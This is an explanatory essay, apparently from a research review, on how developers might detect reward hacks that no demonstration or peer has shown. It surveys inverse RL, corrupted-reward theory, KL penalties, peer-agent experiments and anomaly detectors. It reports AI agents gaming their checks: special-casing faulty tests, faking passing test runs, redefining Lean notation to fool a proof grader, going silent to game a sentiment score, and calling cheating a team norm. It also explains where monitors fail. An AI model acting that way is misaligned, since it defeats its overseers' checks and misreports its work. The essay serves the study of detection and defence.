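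These results concern how often an imitator leaves the demonstrated situations, but even perfect imitation would not show whether pressing the button is wrong. The guarantees compare the learner's reward with the expert's, whatever the reward function is. In the grid, a perfect imitator walks to the exit and earns 1, as the demonstrators did, whether the button is worth 0 or 10.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

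Inverse reinforcement learning seems better suited to the problem. It infers a reward function from demonstrations, and that function gives a value to every situation, including those nobody demonstrated. The function would therefore give some value to the button.

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. More data of the same kind does not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead the expert to behave identically, they produce data with the same distribution, so no method that uses only this data can distinguish them.

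Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unchanged. One such change, *potential shaping*, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. After discounting, the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. The rewards of individual steps change, but the best policies stay the same, so a developer who wants only a good policy for the same environment doesn't need to know Φ.

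The ambiguity about the button can change which policy is best. Algorithms often handle this ambiguity with a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as much as possible from worse ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a penalty on rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal.

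Either rule would tend to give the button a low value, which is right if pressing it is an exploit. But suppose the top row also contains a doorway that leads to the exit in fewer steps, and the demonstrators never noticed it. The penalty would count against the doorway too. The button's low value would come from assuming that the demonstrators made the best available choices, not from anything they did near the button. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, warns that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal.

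### When ignoring the button is evidence

The conclusion about the grid assumes that the demonstrators did not know about the button. If they knew what it did and walked past it, their choice is evidence about its value, even though no demonstration includes a press. In that case, the premise that demonstrations are evidence only about the situations they cover is false.

How strong this evidence is depends on how reliably the demonstrator chooses the better option. A common model is the *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator, who chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power β times its value. A higher β means fewer mistakes. If the exit is worth 1 and the button is worth v, the probability of walking to the exit is

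P(exit) = e^β / (e^β + e^(βv)).

With β = 1, a demonstrator who knows about the button walks to the exit 73.1% of the time if the button is worth 0, but about 0.012% of the time if it is worth 10. A single walk to the exit therefore favours a value of 0 over a value of 10 by about 5,900 to 1.

The number falls quickly if the demonstrator is less reliable or may not have known about the button. The table assumes that someone who doesn't know about the button always walks to the exit.

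| Demonstrator | P(exit) if button is worth 10 | P(exit) if button is worth 0 | Evidence for "worthless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the button, β = 1 | 0.012% | 73.1% | 5,900 to 1 |
| Knows about the button, β = 0.1 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 90% likely to know, β = 1 | 10.0% | 75.8% | 7.6 to 1 |
| 50% likely to know, β = 1 | 50.0% | 86.6% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Doesn't know | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

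A 10% chance that the demonstrator was unaware of the button removes almost all of the evidence, because someone unaware of it would also walk to the exit. Repeating the demonstration can weaken the evidence further. If the same person, who is 90% likely to know about the button, walks to the exit ten times in a row, the ratio falls from 7.6 after the first walk to about 1.4 after the tenth. Under this model, someone who knew about a worthless button would still press it about 27% of the time, so ten walks without a press suggest that the person did not know about it.

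The same evidence also does little to distinguish a pointless button from a harmful one. Even if we are certain that the demonstrator knows about the button, and β = 1, one walk to the exit favours a button value of −10 over 0 by only about 1.4 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who eventually tries every available action, leaves rewards completely unconstrained only for transitions that nobody can reach. A demonstrator who always acts optimally never presses a worthless button. The rewards in places this demonstrator never visits remain almost unconstrained, as long as leaving the usual path doesn't look better than staying on it. In the grid, the button could still be worth 10, but only if stepping off the path carried a penalty of more than 9 (ignoring discounting). These results assume that the demonstrator knows the environment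 and that the learner has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses. Skalse and colleagues note that people are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

The argument about unseen exploits therefore applies only when the demonstrator did not know of the exploit or could not use it. It applies to the Q\*bert bug, which was apparently unknown, and to the simulated body's physics glitch, which a person demonstrating how to walk cannot use. It often does not apply to special-casing the tests in a programming task. Many programmers know they could do this, so when they write a general solution, their choice is some evidence that special-casing is wrong.

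A demonstrator may also know about an exploit that did not work at the time. Suppose the button was disconnected during the demonstrations and someone later connected it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can depend on an action's outcome, demonstrations in one environment may place no constraint on the action's expected reward in another environment where its outcomes have different probabilities. The demonstrators' indifference to the disconnected button would then be no evidence about the reward for pressing it once it was connected.

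Demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can reduce this ambiguity by narrowing down the reward when the expert's choices follow a standard model with some randomness, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that as few as two environments can be enough and studies how to choose them, because expert demonstrations are expensive. This would help with the button only if at least one environment had a working button and an expert who knew what it did, which a developer who has not thought of the exploit could arrange only by luck.

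### When the reward itself may be wrong

In the grid, the agent also has evidence from the proxy reward, which is 10 for pressing the button. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) asks what an agent can learn when the rewards it observes may be wrong. In its model, a state s has a true reward R(s), but the agent observes C_s(R(s)), where the corruption function C_s may change the value. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C_s turns any true reward into the maximum, 1. Elsewhere, it may leave the reward unchanged.

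"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem for an agent that has no information about how its reward may be corrupted. The theorem bounds *regret*, the true reward that the agent loses compared with an agent that knows the true reward function. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

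The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. If a state's true reward is 0.8 in one world, it is 0.2 in the other, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same reward in both. The agent therefore acts identically in the two worlds, and its true rewards across them add up to 1 at every step, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other. The robot cannot avoid this problem by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because the reward for baking could be the corrupt one and the reward for showering genuine.

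Partial knowledge may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments in which at most two states are corrupt and most states have fairly high true rewards. An agent that used the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones could still have nearly the worst possible regret. This happens because the agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, every observation of the shower's reward comes from the corrupted sensor.

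Observing the reward from somewhere else can solve this problem. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts the agent's observations, which the agent knows. The table compares ordinary feedback with what Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one room while it is in the other.

| Feedback | Observed in room A | Observed in room B | True rewards still possible (A, B) |
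|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A = 0 | B = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the observations in both rooms agree, and they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, observations from five states are enough, because at least three must be correct and the agent can go with the majority.

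Demonstrations are a weak form of decoupled feedback. When a supervisor turns left, the agent usually learns something only about the places within a few steps to the left. The agent may also misperceive the supervisor's actions in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues conclude that learning from a supervisor's actions is unlikely to solve the problem completely. They have more confidence in stories, which can describe any situation, and in careful human evaluations made where the agent cannot affect them.

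A developer could ask the designers in advance whether they want anyone to press the button. The button cannot corrupt their answer, but the developer must first think of the question. If nobody knows about the exploit, the developer can ask only after the agent has found it and someone has noticed.

### What a training record can reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove similar limits for language models trained with automated checks, such as tests for code. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The training record may contain every prompt, answer and reward, along with the model's parameters.

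Imagine two versions of the same training run, one in which every answer the checker accepts is correct and one in which some are hacks. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the training records have the same distribution. A monitor that uses only the record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both, which is no better than guessing. Moya and colleagues also prove that even when hacks are known to exist, a monitor cannot identify with certainty which accepted answers are hacks. No method that uses only the record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers.

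The proof treats any labelling of the accepted answers as possible, including one in which a lone "{" is the correct answer to a maths problem. A person or model that understands the task can rule out many of these labellings by reading the answers. The result therefore allows a detector to catch unseen exploits, but only if the detector has knowledge about correctness that the rewards do not provide.

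Audits can supply this knowledge. In the paper's method, an auditor checks whether some of the accepted answers are correct, and the training algorithm uses the auditor's labels to make hacks less likely and correct answers more likely. In an experiment with a language model, ordinary training raised the reward while correctness fell, and the audits reversed this trend. An audit works on an exploit that nobody has described, as long as the auditor can recognise that the answer is wrong.

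### Limiting an exploit without identifying it

An imitator treats the button differently from the path. No demonstrator pressed the button, so a good imitator gives pressing it a low probability, and developers can use this to flag unfamiliar actions. But the imitator also gives the doorway a low probability, because no demonstrator used it either, even though it is a better route to the exit. Observing other agents would help only if some of them had tried the button or the doorway. Inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as uncertain in new situations, can represent this uncertainty but not resolve it.

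Developers can also use an imitator to restrict a policy directly. They commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from a *base policy*, often the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which for a policy π and a base policy b is the sum over actions of π(a) log(π(a)/b(a)). The divergence is large when the policy often does things that the base policy rarely does.

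The penalty limits exploits but does not distinguish them from correct answers. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the base policy times e^(r/λ), where r is its reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original ratio. Suppose the base policy writes a correct answer 19% of the time, an accepted exploit 1% of the time and a rejected answer 80% of the time. With rewards of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, and λ = 0.2, the best policy writes correct answers about 92.5% of the time and exploits about 4.9%. Exploits are still one in 20 accepted answers, but they are almost five times as common overall. This calculation treats each prompt separately. Training a neural network on one prompt also changes its answers to others, so the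 share of exploits among accepted answers can rise or fall.

A stronger penalty for departing from the base policy makes exploits rarer but also limits legitimate improvements. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that staying close to a poor base policy limits performance, while weakening the penalty lets the trained policy exploit errors in the reward again.

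Everitt and colleagues analyse another way to limit exploits, called *quantilisation*. The agent chooses at random among states with a high observed reward instead of taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are plentiful, its average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent never learns which states are corrupt, and the guarantee depends on corrupt states being rare among those with high rewards.

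### When closeness to an imitator fails

A KL penalty works best when the base policy is trustworthy, but developers usually have only an imitation of the people they trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such an imitation may not keep an agent close to those people. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, while an imitator presses it with a probability of one in a million because it cannot rule the action out. An agent that presses it with the same probability has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, who never presses it.

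Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives simpler ones more weight. Two possible explanations are "always walk to the exit" and "walk to the exit, but do whatever earns the most reward after standing next to a button". If no demonstrator has ever stood next to a button, both fit the data equally well. The second is slightly longer, so it starts with less weight, but the demonstrations don't reduce its weight relative to the first. If the extra clause takes 10 bits to write, the second explanation keeps at least 1/1,024 of the weight of the first.

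An agent can take advantage of this by behaving normally until something new happens and then maximising its reward. The KL penalty is small because the imitator already assigns this behaviour some probability. The theorem's bound depends on how simple the new event and the reward are to describe and on a term for the imitator's predictions, but not directly on the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations help only by using up simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

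An experiment tested part of the argument by training an agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher talking to a student. The same model without this training played the student and served as the base policy. The reward was a separate sentiment model's score of how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). Ten nats are enough for the agent to adopt a pattern that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000.

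With a budget of 20 nats, the agent acting as teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the silence. After that, the base model also predicted silence, so continuing it used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

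Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed close enough to the imitator to meet its budget but departed much further from the people the imitator had learned from. Lengthening the conversations without increasing the budget left silence about as frequent when the budget was 10 nats and made it more frequent when the budget was 20.

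The experiment is a modest test of the theorem, because Mixtral is not the idealised imitator and a teacher staying silent is a much simpler exploit than an agent waiting for a new event. But the experiment does show that an agent can use a small budget to push an imitator into a simple pattern that its demonstrators would rarely or never have produced.

They instead propose an imitator that asks for help. It considers every explanation of the demonstrations that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do. If the true explanation is among those it considers, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An action the demonstrator would never take then has a probability of zero, and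 no agent with a finite KL budget can take it.

In the grid, an agent restricted in this way could not press the button if the demonstrator never would, even though no demonstration had covered the button. The same restriction could keep the agent from using the doorway, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may limit how far an agent can surpass people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the important explanations.

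## What the behaviour of peers reveals and what it hides

Developers often run many agents on the same or similar problems and let them read one another's work. Peers can serve as examples to copy, as a baseline for what agents normally do, or as witnesses who report what they find. An exploit that no peer has used causes a different problem in each role. An agent that learns by copying has no example of the exploit to learn from, which is the same coverage problem that demonstrations have. A monitor that compares an agent with its peers will find the exploit unusual, but it will also find a new honest solution unusual. A witness may recognise the exploit as cheating without having seen anyone use it, but it has to come across the exploit first.

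### What clean peers leave open

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with a faulty visible test that correct code could not pass. They had instructions not to special-case the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

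Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16. Each team shared a file of the code its members had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. The file was empty in the first round, but 133 of 408 agents (33%) still cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents given that sentence while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

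These agents cheated without an example from a teammate. The exploit was absent from the team's record, but special-casing is a well-known trick, so they had probably seen it in training. Even so, a developer who had watched the agents only without the sentence would have had a poor idea of how the same model would behave when given it.

Larger groups of clean peers can mislead in the same way. In another experiment, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated when the shared file was empty. When the file contained the work of six honest teammates, all of whom had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated. The teammates had not shown anyone how to cheat, but their failures were evidence that correct code would not pass. In some larger networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on one problem, while the same model often cheated on another.

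### How copying makes an exploit look normal

In the later rounds of the team experiment, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams with cheats in their files may also have had problems that made cheating more tempting. Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting the files. When the file contained one accepted cheat instead of none, gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%. The older gpt-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58% instead of 17%.

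Agents can still use a rejected cheat to pass the test, and many copied one. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying only from 96% to 68%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

As an exploit spreads, it also becomes part of the normal behaviour against which a monitor compares agents. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. A monitor that flagged anything done by fewer than 5% of peers could have caught the planted agent while it was alone, but would have missed the same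 exploit one round later. Comparing agents with a baseline that people have already checked avoids this problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This resistance does not extend to every Claude model or every kind of exploit. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied exploits far more readily than GPT-5.5.

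Hu and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach small open models about the software that runs coding tests, then trained them with reinforcement learning until they learned to fool it. One model mostly added a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass, while another mostly ended the test run early with an exit code that signals success. The researchers then gave fourteen other models a new task, with 3, 5 or 10 of the trained models' submissions from other tasks as reference code.

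When shown ten examples of the configuration-file exploit, Opus 4.7 used it in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The early-exit exploit spread less, reaching 18.6% for Opus 4.7. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file resembles ordinary test infrastructure, whereas a bare exit command seems unrelated to the task. GPT-5.5 was less resistant than its first answers implied. When its first attempt failed and it could revise the code using the error messages, it used the configuration-file exploit in 24.9% of cases.

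An exploit can also outlast the agent that introduced it. In a chain, each agent receives k passing submissions from the agent before it. If a small share x of those submissions contain the exploit, the chance that an agent sees exactly one is about kx. Let θ₁ be the chance that it then writes the exploit itself, and u₀ the chance that it passes the test when it sees no exploit. The share of exploits among the next agent's passing submissions is then about Rx, where

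R = kθ₁ / u₀.

The exploit spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose k = 5 and θ₁ = 10%. On an easy task that agents pass 80% of the time, R is about 0.6, so an exploit in 2% of submissions falls to about 1.3% at the next step. On a hard task that they pass 20% of the time, R is 2.5, and the share rises to about 5%, because there are fewer honest successes to dilute the exploit. In the experiments, chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents amplified the early exit on hard tasks, and the code comments that justified it became more frequent and more persuasive.

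These figures cover only three exploits that the researchers already knew. The researchers counted a submission only if a detector found one of the three and the code passed the ordinary test run but failed a stricter one. Some of their models also hard-coded answers to the test cases, and that code passed the stricter run. A fourth exploit could therefore have spread through the chains without appearing in the results.

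### Learning that cheating is the team's norm

Agents can pick up a justification from a peer as well as a method. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested this in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* with 420 teams. A team consisted of three agents running on the same model and a fourth member that followed a script. Each of the 1,260 agents had its own coding task, with one test that contradicted the instructions. After all three had run their tests, the scripted peer said that it had hard-coded the expected answer and that everyone does this, said that it had left the test failing and reported it, or stayed silent. The researchers assigned these conditions at random.

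| Model | Cheated, honest peer | Cheated, silent peer | Cheated, cheating peer | Read the peer's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.0% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.3% | 100% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
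| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 55.7% | 62.9% | 66.2% | 79.2% |

The overall differences are small because four of the seven models cheated almost always or never. DeepSeek accounts for much of the effect. Timing also helps explain the small differences. 86.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the wrong expected answer into their code before the peer posted anything, and none of them read the message, so the peer could not have influenced that choice.

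Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal or common practice when the cheating peer had sent a message, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. They often called it "the team norm", although only one teammate had admitted to it. A monitor that learns what is normal from the same team can make the same mistake.

### One discovery in a swarm of 100

Google DeepMind researchers saw an exploit they had not planted arise and spread, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could message one another, and the system added every accepted proof to a shared library. The instructions forbade cheating.

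The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one agent, stuck on a bug in how the grader read its answers, found a larger flaw. The grader blocked a few Lean commands but not the one for defining local notation. An agent could therefore redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true while its text stayed the same. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs in the library, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes. By 12:43, the grader had accepted proofs of all 34 remaining problems.

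At 12:15, the library contained 37 honest proofs and no sign of the exploit, although the loophole had been there from the start. Less than half an hour later, the exploit accounted for 48% of the library, assuming all the later proofs used it. Only 14 of the 100 agents had cheated, so the exploit's share of accepted work greatly overstated how many peers approved of it. The exploit was also fast, and each problem closed as soon as an agent solved it.

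Five of the 14 cheaters had at first refused. One of them reasoned that the threat of punishment seemed to be a bluff, because its peers had submitted false proofs without consequences. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found a similar effect in purchasing agents choosing between cheap suppliers and the certified ones that a regulation favoured. When penalties were low, news that a peer had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance by 28 percentage points for Grok and 41 for Nemotron 3 Super, but had no statistically significant effect on the other ten models. For these agents, a peer's unpunished violation was evidence about enforcement, but not about whether the designers approved.

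### Peers as witnesses

The swarm is also the best evidence against this pessimism about peers. Twenty-four of the 100 agents objected to the cheating without being asked. One audited the library, worked out that the proofs were empty and messaged three others. Another confirmed the flaw with a test file, chose not to exploit it, warned the swarm and filed a bug report naming the method. These agents had no list of known exploits, but they understood what a proof was supposed to establish and saw that these proofs did not establish it. A witness can therefore flag a new type of exploit the first time it encounters one.

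Of the 100 agents, 62 never noticed the exploit and kept working on honest proofs until the problems ran out. Of the 38 that noticed, 24 objected, but their complaints went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run, so even a correct and detailed report did not stop the exploit. Before the discovery, the agents had nothing to report, so the silence of all 100 was no evidence that the grader was sound.

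Whether an agent reports what it knows about a peer's cheating depends heavily on the model. In the teams that Ozer and colleagues studied, the Claude models mentioned the cheating in about 87% to 97% of their final reports, and the other models in 0% to 20%. Telling agents that a human auditor was reading the team chat made little difference. 31.0% of all agents reported the peer when they were told this, compared with 29.0% when they were not. The test was also easy for the agents, because the peer had admitted to cheating.

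Reports can slow the spread of an exploit if they reach other agents early. In one of Vaid's experiments, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another, where the file contained a single cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. These cheats had no label. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated when the file labelled the cheat "accepted", compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled. The warning's location also mattered. When a note appeared above an honest agent's code in the shared file, 78 of 84 agents cheated, almost as many as the 81 who cheated without it.

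Working in a team can also make agents less likely to look for problems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, with a safety goal and a cost goal that could not both be met. They compared a single agent to a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was about 59 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The teams ran the complete program on real data less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they found.

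Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close this gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole system who could change any file. The harm here was a bad trade-off, not a reward hack, but an exploit can similarly go unnoticed when each agent checks only its own part.

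### Witnesses with the same blind spot

Several witnesses who all approve of a rollout provide less assurance than their number suggests if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

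k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above about 2.6.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the corresponding formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

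p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. If the more accurate model erred only where the other did, the figure would be 5%. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%, five times the independent rate. For two monitors, the formula gives the share of exploits that both would pass as honest.

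Choosing witnesses from different model families may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read 15 models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

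Some shared errors are visible without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and this check cannot distinguish them from two correct models.

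Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general limit. Suppose three judges each score an answer 0.9. Its true quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.2 with all three judges overrating it by 0.7. The judges give the same scores and agree completely in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can tell the two apart. Identifying a shared error therefore requires further assumptions or a measurement from outside the group.

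These experiments and proofs concern judges of sentences, claims and answers, so the size of the effect for reward hacks is uncertain. The DeepMind agents all ran on the same model but reacted to the exploit in different ways. A group that shares a model can therefore include a member whose behaviour reveals an exploit, but agreement among its members is weak evidence that no exploit is present.

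Hidden tests are one possible outside measurement, and Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes them. They would expose most special-casing, because code written to match the visible tests usually fails on new inputs, but they would not expose a copied reference solution.

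## Anomaly detection against a trusted policy

A *trusted policy* is one that people have examined and found acceptable, though a better one may exist. It can serve as a baseline that doesn't drift as an exploit spreads. A developer can compare a new policy with it and flag the new one if it behaves very differently, so nobody has to describe an exploit in advance. The method assumes that cheating policies differ from the trusted one more than honest policies do.

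Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, turned this idea into a test for detectors. They first trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They used nine proxy rewards, most flawed in a different way, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks.

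### The car that stopped merging

In one traffic task, a policy controls cars that join a highway from a ramp, while the other cars follow a standard model of human driving. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there.

Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten might travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine don't have to brake and might travel at 25, which raises the average speed of all ten cars to 22.5. But the stopped car's passengers remain stuck, so the average commute gets much longer.

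Five of the nine proxies led to policies with a low true reward, and in four of these the behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging and had little reason to expect the next size up to behave differently.

Some Riverraid agents also found an exploit that the researchers had not planned. The proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. These agents triggered a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

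### Scoring a policy by its distance

The Polynomaly benchmark contains 74 policies from four traffic tasks and one COVID task. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and the team left out ambiguous cases. The detector gets a trusted policy but not the true reward. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized network, because networks of these sizes earned a reasonable true reward without hacking.

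The detectors score an unknown policy in four steps:

1. Run the unknown policy, for 5 rollouts in traffic or 32 in the COVID simulation.
2. At regular intervals, record the probabilities P that it gives to the possible actions, and the probabilities Q that the trusted policy would give in the same situation.
3. Measure the distance between P and Q.
4. Combine the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

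Pan and colleagues used two distances. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2, using the KL divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M).

Comparing each policy with M keeps the result finite, because M gives some probability to everything that either policy does. The Hellinger distance, in the form that the researchers used, is

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²,

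where the sum runs over the actions a. (Textbooks usually take the square root of this, and an integral replaces the sum for continuous actions such as acceleration.) Both measures are 0 when the policies agree. When the policies have no action in common, the first reaches about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and the second reaches 1.

In the COVID simulation, the policy chooses each day whether to tighten, loosen or maintain restrictions. Suppose the trusted policy gives these choices probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, and the unknown policy gives them 80%, 10% and 10%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence for that day is then about 0.31 and the Hellinger distance about 0.33.

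The table shows how well each detector separated problematic policies from acceptable ones, measured by AUROC.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck: wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merging: wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging: speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging: speed in place of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
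| COVID: political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

### Why every detector failed somewhere

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The mean Jensen-Shannon detector did slightly worse than guessing on COVID and barely better than guessing on the task in which cars stop merging. Pan and colleagues conclude only that different detectors suit different tasks, but the way the scores combine may explain why.

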